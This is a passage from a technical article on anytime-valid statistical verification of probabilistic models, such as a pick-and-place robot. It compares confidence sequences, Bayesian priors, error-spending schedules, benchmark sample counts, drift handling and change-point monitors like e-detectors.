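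This seems to contradict the earlier result that repeated checks of a fair coin are certain to produce an error. Suppose an experimenter with a uniform prior stops and claims that p > ½ as soon as the posterior probability of p > ½ is at least 0.975. Five heads in a row raise it to 63/64 ≈ 0.984, and a fair coin produces them with probability 1/32. The probability of a false claim is 0.051 by the eighth toss and approaches 1 as the number of tosses allowed grows without limit.

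Both results are correct, but they concern different collections of coins. If the coins' probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, most of the coins that lead the experimenter to stop do favour heads, and at most 2.5% of the claims are false. Exactly fair coins have probability zero under this prior, so they do not affect the average. Calibration only has to hold on average over the prior, whereas coverage has to hold for every p.

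The Bayesian promise therefore depends on the prior, and optional stopping can make a wrong prior much more harmful. Suppose half of the coins are exactly fair and the other half are uniformly spread, but the experimenter still uses the uniform prior. With one check after a large, fixed number of tosses, a fair coin leads to a false claim with probability 0.025 and a spread-out coin leads to a correct one with probability of about 0.5. About 5% of the claims are then false. If the experimenter checks after every toss without limit, all the fair coins eventually lead to a false claim, and about two thirds of all claims are false. (It would take extremely long to get that far. By the eighth toss, the proportion is 19%.)

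Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald made this objection in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021). They varied and extended Rouder's simulations and found that resistance to optional stopping can fail when researchers use default or pragmatic priors, which are chosen by convention or for convenience. They say most practical applications of Bayesian hypothesis tests use such priors. Certain priors for quantities such as an unknown scale cause no difficulty, while the most troublesome are those that depend on the design of the experiment.

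Jeffreys' rule, a common method for choosing a prior, is an example of such dependence. For a fixed number of trials, it gives a prior density proportional to p^(−1/2) · (1 − p)^(−1/2). For sampling until a fixed number of failures, the second exponent becomes −1. An engineer who uses Jeffreys' rule has to know the stopping rule before choosing a prior, so the argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant no longer applies.

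Which side is right depends on what the engineer wants to promise. A manufacturer with records of thousands of similar robots may have a well-founded prior. It can then report that, given this prior, the new robot meets its requirement with posterior probability 0.95, without correcting for repeated checks. The report has to state the prior, because readers can't interpret the probability without it. For a single new system, there are usually no such records, and the δ of a verification result is supposed to hold whatever the true probabilities are. A posterior probability does not give that guarantee, even after a single check.

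The Bayesian argument does not justify the linearly updating intervals either. Calibration applies to posterior probabilities, but these intervals contain a range of posterior means. After 1,000 balanced trials, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give only about a quarter probability to p lying in that range. An engineer who wants to keep a prior and still have coverage for every p can use the prior–posterior ratio from the section on e-processes.

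## What each method costs in interval width and samples

A guarantee that holds at every sample size needs wider intervals than one that holds at a single planned sample size. Some of the extra width is unavoidable, and the rest depends on the method. The choice between Hoeffding's inequality and exact binomial probabilities often affects the width more than the number of checks does.

### The unavoidable part

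When the sample size n is fixed in advance, the width of a good interval shrinks like √(1/n). A confidence sequence built around the observed frequency can't shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n), because of the law of the iterated logarithm. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, prove the same limit in a way that extends to other problems, such as logistic regression. They turn estimation into a series of tests between nearby parameter values and add up the tests' errors over time.

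A rough argument for coin tosses shows why n·w² must grow like ln ln n in a confidence sequence, where w is the interval's half-width after n tosses. The interval cannot contain both ½ and ½ + 3w, so it can be used to test which of the two is the true value. Any such test has an error probability of at least about exp(−C·n·w²), where C is a constant. A fixed-time interval may have the same error probability at every n, so n·w² can stay constant. In a confidence sequence, the probability of an error at one or more sample sizes must be at most δ. Each time the data double, half of them are new, so the error probabilities at successive doublings roughly add up. Their sum stays finite only if the error probability at the k-th doubling falls slightly faster than 1/k, which requires n·w² to grow like ln k. Since k is about log₂ n, ln k grows like ln ln n.

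The factor √(ln ln n) grows extremely slowly, from 1.39 after a thousand samples to 1.82 after a trillion, so at realistic sample sizes the constants in a formula affect the width more than its growth rate does. Howard and colleagues report in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that one of their constructions stays within twice the width of the textbook normal interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. They also point out that no method can be tightest at every sample size. All sample sizes share one total error probability δ, so an interval that is narrower at some sizes has to be wider at others.

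### Half-widths after 1,000 samples

Suppose 500 of 1,000 trials succeed and δ = 0.05. The half-width of the Beta mixture with uniform weights takes a few steps to calculate. The method keeps a candidate q as long as n + 1 = 1,001 times the binomial probability of the observed count is at least δ. Writing q = ½ − d,

Pr(500 successes in 1,000 trials, if q is true) = 0.02523 · (1 − 4d²)⁵⁰⁰,

where 0.02523 is the probability for q = ½. The lower limit of the interval is the q at which

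1,001 · 0.02523 · (1 − 4d²)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Therefore (1 − 4d²)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.00198, which gives 1 − 4d² = 0.98763 and d = 0.056. By symmetry, the upper limit is equally far from ½.

The other half-widths come from the formulas in earlier sections. The "tenth planned check" is the tenth check on a schedule the engineer fixed in advance, and it falls at 1,000 samples.

| Method | When the engineer may check | Half-width |
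| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper–Pearson, full δ | once, at 1,000 samples | 0.031 |
| Hoeffding, full δ | once, at 1,000 samples | 0.043 |
| Normal mixture, tuned for 1,000 samples | at any time | 0.048 |
| Beta mixture, uniform weights | at any time | 0.056 |
| Clopper–Pearson, squared spending | tenth planned check | 0.057 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | at any time | 0.065 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending | tenth planned check | 0.066 |
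| Hoeffding, halving | tenth planned check | 0.073 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending | after every sample | 0.095 |
| Hoeffding, halving | after every sample | 0.59 |

The last interval covers everything from 0 to 1, so it gives the engineer no information even after a thousand samples. Among the usable methods, the widest interval is about three times as wide as the narrowest. Width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the method with the widest interval needs about nine times as many samples to match the narrowest.

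When there is only one probability to estimate, the Beta mixture interval is 1.77 times as wide as a single Clopper–Pearson interval, so it needs about three times as many samples to reach the same width. The extra width makes it valid to stop sampling at any time. The relative difference is smaller in a larger model, because every method already has to work with a small share of δ. With 1,000 uncertain state–action pairs, each gets δ = 0.00005. The half-widths for the same data are then 0.064 for a single Clopper–Pearson check and 0.080 for the Beta mixture, so the Beta mixture needs about 1.6 times as many samples.

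The table also shows that the rate at which an interval shrinks matters little. The stitched interval shrinks at the best possible rate, and the Beta mixture at the slower √(ln n / n). But the stitched interval would become the narrower of the two only after about half a million samples at p = ½, where Hoeffding-type formulas do best, and after about 10⁷⁰ samples at p = 0.96.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith attribute part of the width of confidence sequences to their unlimited validity. Their own intervals, which are not valid beyond a last sample size, indicate how large that part is. A standard approximation for Brownian motion gives a margin of about 2.84 standard errors if the last sample size is ten times the first, and 3.07 if it is a hundred times, compared with 1.96 for a single check. The normal mixture has no last sample size, and its margin is 3.04 standard errors at the sample size for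 which the engineer tuned it. Most of the extra width therefore comes from allowing continuous checking over even a tenfold range, and removing the limit adds little.

The normal mixture's margin can be much wider away from the sample size it is tuned for. It is 3.2 standard errors at ten times that size, 3.8 at a tenth of it and 8.9 at a hundredth. Howard and colleagues advise tuning for the low end of the expected range when the amount of data is uncertain.

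### How many trials the robot needs

As before, each step of the pick-and-place task gets δ = 0.025, and the robot passes when the product of the two lower limits reaches 0.90. If both steps have an observed success rate of 0.96, each lower limit has to be about √0.90 ≈ 0.9487, so the margin below the observed rate may be at most 0.0113. The required number of trials per step is then roughly:

| Method | When the engineer may check | Trials per step |
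| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper–Pearson, full share of δ | once | 1,900 |
| Clopper–Pearson, squared spending | at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, … | 4,000 |
| Beta mixture, uniform weights | at any time | 6,200 |
| Empirical Bernstein, stitched | at any time | 8,700 |
| Clopper–Pearson, squared spending | after every trial | 15,000 |
| Hoeffding, full share of δ | once | 17,000 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | at any time | 38,000 |
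| Hoeffding, squared spending | at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, … | 64,000 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending | after every trial | 110,000 |

One-sided limits would lower the first figure to about 1,500. Compared with a single Clopper–Pearson check, the Beta mixture needs a little more than three times as many trials, and a single Hoeffding check needs nine times as many. Even the crude method of computing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every trial, each with its own share of δ, needs fewer trials than one planned Hoeffding check.

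The difference is much smaller at p = ½, the case that Hoeffding's inequality always allows for. For narrow intervals at this value, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 2.2 times as many samples as Clopper–Pearson for δ = 0.1, and 1.4 times as many for δ = 0.001. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that better intervals, together with savings in δ from the model's structure, reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100. This reduction is in addition to any from changing how the engineer handles repeated checks.

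If a program currently reuses the full δ with Hoeffding's interval, repairing it can therefore reduce the number of samples it needs. On this robot, the unrepaired program stops after about 17,000 trials per step without a valid proof that its δ holds, while the Beta mixture gives a valid result after 6,200. For probabilities near ½, however, the Beta mixture needs about 1.7 times as many samples as the reused Hoeffding interval. A program that reuses Clopper–Pearson intervals would also need more data after the repair, whatever the value of p.

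The figure of 1,900 is optimistic for a single check because it is based on observed rates of exactly 0.96. Their average, which largely determines the product of the lower limits, is about as likely to fall below 0.96 as above it. An engineer who plans one check at 1,900 trials therefore has only about an even chance of proving that this robot is good enough, and has no valid way to continue after a near miss. A 90% chance would require about 3,500 trials per step. With the Beta mixture, an unlucky start only makes testing take longer.

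The Beta mixture's requirement also drops from 6,200 trials to about 4,400 if the engineer decides in advance to spread the weights evenly over success rates from 0.9 to 1. The direct test of the whole task, described in the section on e-processes, needs about as many. The doubling schedule with Clopper–Pearson intervals does well here partly by luck, because a check falls soon after the robot has enough data. With slightly lower success rates, the robot could fail the check at 4,000 trials and have to wait for the next one at 8,000.

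Linearly updating intervals do not belong in either table, since they are narrower only because they have no coverage guarantee. With the same observed rates, a program using them would pass the robot after about 840 trials per step, but that figure does not show how many trials are needed to support the result. Meggendorfer and colleagues also say that these intervals preclude the kind of guarantee discussed here.

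### Measurements on single distributions

Kueffner and colleagues compared the methods in two experiments. In the first, they estimated the expected value of the next state for a single action with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors. The probabilities were equal, increased linearly or quadratically across the successors, or included one successor with probability one half. For each combination, they generated 20 slightly randomised distributions and 40 random assignments of values to the successors. They drew 100,000 samples from each distribution and recorded the gap between the lowest and highest expected values that each method allowed, with δ = 0.1.

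The benchmark was a Clopper–Pearson interval that uses the full δ at a single sample size. The value test was always among the best methods, and in almost all settings it gave the narrowest bounds at 100,000 samples. Its bounds were sometimes narrower than the benchmark's, even though staying valid at every sample size unavoidably widens them. This is possible because the benchmark divides δ among the successors, while the value test handles the whole distribution at once. With many successors, avoiding that division can narrow the bounds by more than staying valid at every sample size widens them.

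Halving the share of δ at each planned check gave good bounds at the checks, but the bounds did not improve between checks, and the gaps between checks grew longer. The methods based on Hoeffding's inequality were too conservative, as in the robot example.

The random values favour the value test, because they usually differ from one successor to the next. In real models, an action often has one bad successor and many good ones. Separate intervals can then give the better bound, as in the earlier example with 50 successors. This experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

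### Measurements on whole models

For the second experiment, Kueffner and colleagues used standard benchmark models, including network protocols, a sensor network and grid worlds. The models had between 62 and about 345,000 states. Each method sampled a model until its bounds on the value were close enough together. They ran each method on each model ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and averaged the number of samples.

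A method's score is the geometric mean, over all models, of the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model. A score of 1 would mean the method was the best on every model. In the table, the "separate phases" column shows results for the traditional loop of sampling, inferring and solving, and the "interleaved" column shows results for the newer loop, which updates the bounds after every sample.

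| Statistical method | Separate phases | Interleaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value test | – | 1.3 |
| Beta mixture | – | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, halving | 19 | 1.6 |
| Empirical Bernstein, stitched | – | 2.0 |
| Clopper–Pearson, squared spending | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | – | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding, halving | 22 | 2.7 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 | – |

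Kueffner and colleagues report a 50-fold reduction in samples compared with the previous state of the art. That figure compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone gives a reduction of 50/1.3, or about 38-fold.

Much of this reduction has other causes than the statistics. One way to break it down is to change one part of the program at a time:

- From 50 to 22: much smaller batches and a different sampling strategy, still with Hoeffding's inequality and halving. The 2019 method's batches are a thousand times larger, so it can collect far more data than it needs before it checks again.
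- From 22 to 6.8: squared spending, with batches that grow more slowly than doubling.
- From 6.8 to 3.3: interleaved solving, with the same inequality and the same spending function.
- From 3.3 to 1.3: the value test in place of Hoeffding's inequality with squared spending.

The four factors are about 2.3, 3.2, 2.1 and 2.5, though taking the steps in a different order would divide the total differently. Only the last step replaces a planned schedule with a confidence sequence, and it also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with something more efficient. Clopper–Pearson intervals at planned checks score 1.6 in the interleaved loop, better than several of the confidence sequences. Another confidence sequence, which bets trial by trial but relies on Hoeffding's inequality, scores 11. As with the robot, how a method handles the variance matters at least as much as how it handles time.

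The improvement from 6.8 to 3.3 is also less uniform than the averages suggest. Both loops choose the action that currently looks best, but Kueffner and colleagues suggest that the interleaved one does better because it updates its estimates after every sample and so directs its sampling better. This benefit has to outweigh a statistical disadvantage, because the interleaved version has to allow for a check after every visit and therefore gives each interval a smaller share of δ.

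The interleaved loop needs far fewer samples than the traditional loop on some models and moderately more on others. On a variant of a consensus protocol, the interleaved loop with Hoeffding's inequality and squared spending needed about 960,000 samples, while the traditional loop needed 82 million. The traditional loop ran out of time on two other models. But it needed fewer samples than the interleaved loop on at least six of the 15 models. On a model based on the game Pac-Man, for example, the traditional loop needed about 48,000 samples and the interleaved loop about 123,000.

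Some features of the scoring also affect the comparison:

- A run that exceeds the time limit counts as twice the worst result of any method on that model. This keeps the averages finite, but the true number of samples could be much higher or lower. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1.
- Kueffner and colleagues chose the required precision separately for each model. It ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and bounds that may lie almost 0.9 apart say very little about a system. Scores at such loose settings mostly reflect how methods behave on small samples.
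- The average number of successors per action is between 1.0 and 2.9, so these models hardly test the value test's advantage on actions with many successors.
- If the program used the stitched Hoeffding formula printed in the paper's appendix, which is twice as wide as necessary, then the score of 2.2 overstates what that method costs.

None of the methods in the benchmark reuses δ, so the scores compare ways of keeping the guarantee but don't show how many extra samples the guarantee requires. Measuring that would mean running the older programs on the same models, with their full δ at every check, and counting how many samples they use and how often their final bounds exclude the true value.

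## When the system changes or the model is redrawn

Every guarantee so far assumes that a state–action pair has the same next-state distribution at every visit. A worn gripper or a new parts supplier can break this assumption while the confidence sequence keeps running. Engineers also change the model itself, for example by splitting one state into two after noticing a pattern in the data. In both cases, the stated δ may no longer apply to the result.

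### Pooling old and new data

Suppose the robot picks up parts with success probability 0.96 for 5,000 trials and 0.85 from then on. The engineer doesn't notice and continues the same Beta confidence sequence, with uniform weights and δ = 0.025. If each period shows exactly its own success rate, the intervals are:

| Trials so far | Current success probability | Observed rate | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
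| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.960 | [0.947, 0.970] |
| 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.942 | [0.928, 0.953] |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.905 | [0.892, 0.917] |
| 20,000 | 0.85 | 0.878 | [0.868, 0.887] |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.856 | [0.851, 0.860] |

The interval narrows as data accumulate. From 6,000 trials onwards it excludes the old probability, but it doesn't contain the new one, 0.85, until about 124,000 trials. If placing still succeeds with probability 0.96, the two lower limits after 10,000 trials multiply to 0.849, but the robot now completes the task with probability 0.816. The engineer's lower bound is therefore false, even though the calculation contains no mistake.

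### Guarantees for a running average

When p changes between trials, some confidence sequences remain valid for the running average (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. The exponential factors behind the Hoeffding-type methods have an expected value of at most 1 for whatever p applies at each trial, so their product is still a supermartingale. In the example, a normal mixture tuned for 10,000 trials gives 0.905 ± 0.016 after 10,000 trials, and the true average is 0.905. The proof for the Beta interval doesn't apply directly to a changing p, because it tests one fixed value.

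A running average describes past performance. It doesn't limit the current probability, which in this example lies well outside the interval.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use a running average to check a model while the system operates. Before each step, the model predicts the next state, and a scoring rule then compares the prediction with the outcome. One such rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The monitor reports a confidence sequence for the average expected score so far. After t steps its margin is

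( √(2.13 · N · g + 1.76 · σ² · g²) + 1.33 · σ · g ) / t, with g = 2 · ln(π · ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ).

N is the larger of 1 and the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their earlier averages, and σ is the range of possible scores. The printed formula is undefined while N equals 1, because ln N is then 0, so the program needs another rule for the first few steps.

If the robot's model predicts success with probability 0.96, the expected Brier score is 0.077 when the model is right and 0.279 when the true probability is 0.85. With δ = 0.05, the monitor's interval would exclude 0.077 about 770 trials after the change.

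Henzinger and colleagues also compare two models on the same data. In tests on eight Markov chains, they corrupted the true model and measured how many observations the monitor needed to identify the original as the better model. When they had inverted the transition probabilities, it needed between 29 and 52 on average. When they had only added noise, it needed between 71 and 105 on five chains and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three.

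### Windows and forgetting

An engineer who wants to know the current probability can discard all but the last w trials. If w is 1,000, then after 1,000 new trials the window contains no data from before the change. Hoeffding's interval then covers the average probability within the window.

A fixed window can't give a useful guarantee indefinitely. Windows that don't overlap contain independent data, so if each one has the same positive chance of a miss, a miss is certain eventually. The engineer has to let the margin grow or limit the number of windows. For 100 planned windows of 1,000 trials each, with a total δ of 0.025 across all of them, the margin is 0.067.

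To bound the current probability, the engineer also needs a limit on how fast it can change. If it moves by at most 0.00001 per trial, the current value differs from the window's average by at most about 0.005. A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases this difference. With 100 windows, the total margin is smallest, at 0.053, when each window has about 3,600 trials. More data cannot reduce this margin without stronger assumptions.

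Forgetting can also be gradual. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for learning how a robot moves, uses a power prior to reduce the weight of old data when it detects a change. For example, multiplying all old counts by 0.1 makes 5,000 old trials count as 500. Reducing the weight of old data speeds up learning but doesn't by itself provide coverage.

### The environment-switch experiment

Suilen and colleagues add forgetting to their linearly updating intervals by capping the strengths, which are the numbers of trials that the old interval counts for. New data therefore always have substantial weight.

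Suppose the cap is 100 and the data arrive in batches of 20. Each update gives the old limits a weight of 5/6 and the new frequency a weight of 1/6. After the drop from 0.96 to 0.85, the estimate takes 14 batches, or 280 trials, to come within 0.01 of the new value on average. Without a cap, it would take about 50,000 trials.

But the estimate no longer converges if the system stays the same. At a success probability of 0.96, it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The interval's width shrinks by a factor of 5/6 with every batch and is below 0.0001 after 1,000 trials. The capped interval therefore almost always misses the true probability, even if its centre is a reasonable estimate.

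Suilen and colleagues say the cap slows convergence somewhat in exchange for adaptability. The loss may be smaller in their program than in this calculation, because their program ends a batch only when the visits to some state–action pair or transition have doubled. Late batches can therefore be much larger than the cap, and the newest batch then largely determines the estimate.

On the 30-state chain, Suilen and colleagues tested three caps. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, they swapped the transition probabilities so that the opposite action became the best one. They applied similar caps to single estimates and UCRL2. Linearly updating intervals were the only method that found an optimal policy both before and after the switch, and lower caps made them adapt faster. They left out the Hoeffding variant because its guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

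In these runs, the exploring policy took the action that looked best with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose at random among the others. The researchers repeated the experiment without random choices, and also on the betting game, which switched from favourable to unfavourable. They concluded that random exploration is necessary, especially on the chain. This is probably because a policy that has abandoned an action collects no data about it, so any later improvement in that action goes undetected.

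As in the earlier experiments, good policies don't show that their computed worst-case values were correct.

### An empty intersection as an alarm

A confidence sequence can reveal a change in p without any additional method. The alarm is an empty intersection of its intervals, which can occur only if an interval missed p or an assumption, such as p being constant, was false. If the assumptions hold, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the engineer watches. For the pick-and-place robot, that limit is 0.025 per step, or 0.05 for both steps together. The alarm uses no δ beyond what the intervals already use.

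The alarm is slow, however. In the example, the upper limit does not fall below the lower limit from trial 5,000 (0.947) until about 1,430 trials after the change. If the success probability had dropped to 0.95 instead of 0.85, the alarm would probably never have gone off, because the pooled rate would have stayed above 0.95. Missing that change would do little harm, since a lower limit of 0.947 would still be correct.

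### E-detectors

A gambler who bets specifically on a drop can detect it sooner. Suppose the gambler tests the hypothesis "the success probability is at least 0.95" by predicting 0.85 at every trial. A success multiplies the wealth by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895 and a failure by 0.15/0.05 = 3. After the drop to 0.85, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.070 per trial on average.

The difficulty is that the gambler has been losing money since the first trial. After 5,000 trials at a success probability of 0.96, the wealth is around 10⁻¹³⁶, and winning back the losses would take about 4,500 trials. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every trial and combining them all. One version adds up their values, and the other takes the largest:

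- Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)
- CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Here M₀ = 0, and Lₙ is the factor from trial n, either 0.895 or 3 in the example. Three failures at the start would take the sum to 3, then 12, then 39. The sum settles at 8.5 during a long run of successes.

An e-detector is any non-negative process whose expected value at a stopping time τ, if no change has occurred, is at most the expected value of τ itself. Suppose the engineer raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A. At that moment M is at least A, so

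A ≤ E[M at the alarm] ≤ E[time of the alarm].

A false alarm therefore takes at least A trials to occur on average. If monitoring stops at the first alarm or at trial n, whichever comes first, the probability of a false alarm is at most n/A. With A = 100,000, that bound is 0.05 for the first 5,000 trials. Over an unlimited run, a false alarm is practically certain, so A cannot replace δ.

In exchange, detection is fast, with the alarm coming roughly 150 trials after the drop to 0.85 when A = 100,000. Shin and colleagues also show how to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The e-process that starts at trial j begins with a smaller amount, such as 1/(j(j + 1)), so that the starting amounts add up to at most 1. The delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. It is roughly 300 trials for a change after 5,000 trials when the false-alarm probability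 is limited to 0.025.

The method doesn't require the outcomes to be independent or identically distributed. Shin and colleagues applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than 1. They set the threshold at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

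### Monitoring a verified interval model

Robust verification of an interval MDP allows the probabilities to change at every step, so the worst-case value still holds if the system's probabilities vary within their intervals. Such changes need not trigger an alarm. For example, an engineer who expects the gripper to wear can verify the robot for all success probabilities from 0.93 upwards. The task then succeeds with probability at least 0.93² ≈ 0.865, as long as the success probabilities of both steps stay in that range.

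*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether a system has left such a set. The monitor places only bets that multiply its wealth by an expected factor of at most 1 under every distribution in the set, and it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the system's behaviour changes over time or depends on its whole history.

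In the running example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model allows each move to succeed with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind changes the real success probabilities to 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left. One bet on moves to the right multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. The bet is fair because its expected factor under the model is at most 0.85 · 1.1 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.995. At the real probability of 0.95, it takes about 70 moves to the right to grow a stake of 1 to 20.

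Kurečka and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole model, as in *Alignment Monitoring*, can miss a systematic error of this kind. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, as predicted by a model with probability 0.75 for both directions. Testing every transition separately would reveal the error, but only after many visits to each state. Their monitors let the engineer choose features, such as the direction of movement, and combine the evidence from all transitions that share them. In tests on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, these monitors detected errors considerably sooner than previous monitors.

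They also prove that, for interval models, any monitor with a valid false-alarm bound can be replaced by a betting monitor with the same bound that raises its alarm at least as early on every run. But a period without alarms doesn't prove that the system is still inside the set, because evidence that it has left may not have accumulated yet.

### Restarting with a share of δ

After an alarm, the engineer can discard the old data for the affected state–action pair and start a new confidence sequence for it without restarting the others. If the k-th sequence for a pair uses 1/(k(k + 1)) of that pair's δ, the total never exceeds δ, however many restarts there are.

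With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval is then correct as long as the probability it estimates hasn't changed since its sequence began. This guarantee doesn't cover the delay between a change and the alarm. A false alarm wastes data and part of δ but doesn't make the new intervals wrong. In the example, the second sequence's share of δ is 0.025/6 ≈ 0.0042, and after 1,000 trials at 0.85 its interval is about [0.80, 0.89].

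The new sequence must start at the alarm, not when the change seems to have happened. An engineer who picks the starting point by looking at the data could begin just before an unusual run of failures. To allow this choice, the engineer would have to reserve a share of δ for every possible starting point j. With shares proportional to 1/(j(j + 1)), the margin after 1,000 trials would be about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

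*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, iCPD, that does go back to the estimated moment of change. iCPD updates a prior interval with the same kind of rule that linearly updating intervals use, and looks for a change when the overall frequency leaves the prior interval. It then estimates when the change happened, derives a new prior from the data after that point, and applies the update rule to those same data. This counts the observations twice, so the new interval's width is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

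They tested it with an initial probability of 0.3, a prior interval of [0.2, 0.4] and a change after 500 observations:

| New probability | Change detected at observation | Estimated moment of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.4 | not detected | – |

The delays occur because the overall frequency has to rise above 0.4, which takes on average about 167 new observations if the new probability is 0.7 and 500 if it is 0.5. If the new probability is 0.4, the frequency approaches 0.4 from below. When Zhao and colleagues used only the latest 500 observations, they detected the change to 0.4 too, at observation 924. But a version with both a window and a narrower prior raised four false alarms in a single run with no change. An e-detector would let the engineer choose the false-alarm rate in advance instead of finding it by trial and error.

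### Splitting states after looking at the data

Sometimes the apparent change has a cause that the engineer can record. Suppose placing succeeds with probability 0.99 after a firm grip and 0.90 after an awkward one, and two thirds of grips are firm. The average success rate over both kinds of grip is 0.96. If a faster way of picking up makes half the grips awkward, the average falls to 0.945. The engineer can fix the model by adding the grip as a feature, which splits the state before placing into two.

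When an engineer splits a state in two, the old interval doesn't apply to either new state, because it bounds at most the average over both. Each new state needs its own interval, and the old δ doesn't cover these new intervals if the engineer chose the split by looking at the same data.

For example, suppose a robot places parts on 20 shelves, and the true success probability is 0.96 on each. The engineer computes a separate interval for every shelf, each with a lower limit that is too high with probability 0.025. The engineer then gives the shelf with the highest lower limit its own state and merges the rest. Because the true probability is the same for every shelf, that limit is too high whenever any of the 20 is. The probability of this can be as high as 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40, even though only one shelf has its own state in the final model.

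The simplest remedy is to choose the structure from the existing records and compute the intervals for the new states only from data collected on later visits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses new data for a related purpose. It measures how well the old model still describes a verified system using new runs from the environment the system has moved to, although it expresses the result as a Bayesian probability. Collecting fresh data takes a long time if trials are slow, and the old trials of the split state no longer help to narrow any interval.

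If the engineer can list the possible structures before collecting data, all the data remain usable. Each structure gets part of δ, so the intervals are valid for every structure on the list, including the one the engineer eventually picks. For example, 20 ways of separating one shelf from the others give 40 possible new states, and each state gets 1/40 of the share of δ assigned to placing. At an observed rate of 0.96, a new state needs about 47% more visits to reach the interval width that 1,000 visits would give with the full share. This often takes fewer visits than starting again. The 2023 framework of Zhao and colleagues, applied to an underwater robot that cleans mooring chains, avoids the choice because the robot's model has a separate failure rate for each chain from the beginning.

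Engineers who can't foresee the structures can reserve a share of δ for each revision, such as δ/2 for the original model, δ/6 for the first revision and δ/12 for the second. The intervals for new states must still use only data from after the revision. A smaller share alone wouldn't solve the problem with the shelves, because that problem depends on how many structures the engineer could have chosen, not on how many revisions took place.

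As with successive versions of a model, the shares are needed even with fresh data if the results determine whether a revision happens, because the final report may then rely on either the old interval for placing or the new ones.

Kueffner and colleagues use part of δ to learn which transitions exist. This also takes structure from the data, but unlike an impression that two shelves differ, the claim that no successor is missing has its own error probability.

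### Merging states

Merging states can also make an interval wrong. For example, an engineer might merge two states with success probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 because their records look alike after 200 visits each. With that many visits, the true difference is about one standard error, so it is easy to miss. If the engineer then pools 10,000 visits to each state, the Beta interval at δ = 0.025 is about [0.954, 0.966], which contains neither probability.

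Merging two states without pooling their data needs no extra δ. If the states have valid intervals [0.95, 0.98] and [0.93, 0.97], the engineer can give the merged state the interval [0.93, 0.98]. If both original intervals are correct, the new one contains both probabilities, and the probability may take a different value within it at each visit. The result can be more conservative than before, but the engineer can choose which states to merge after seeing all the data.
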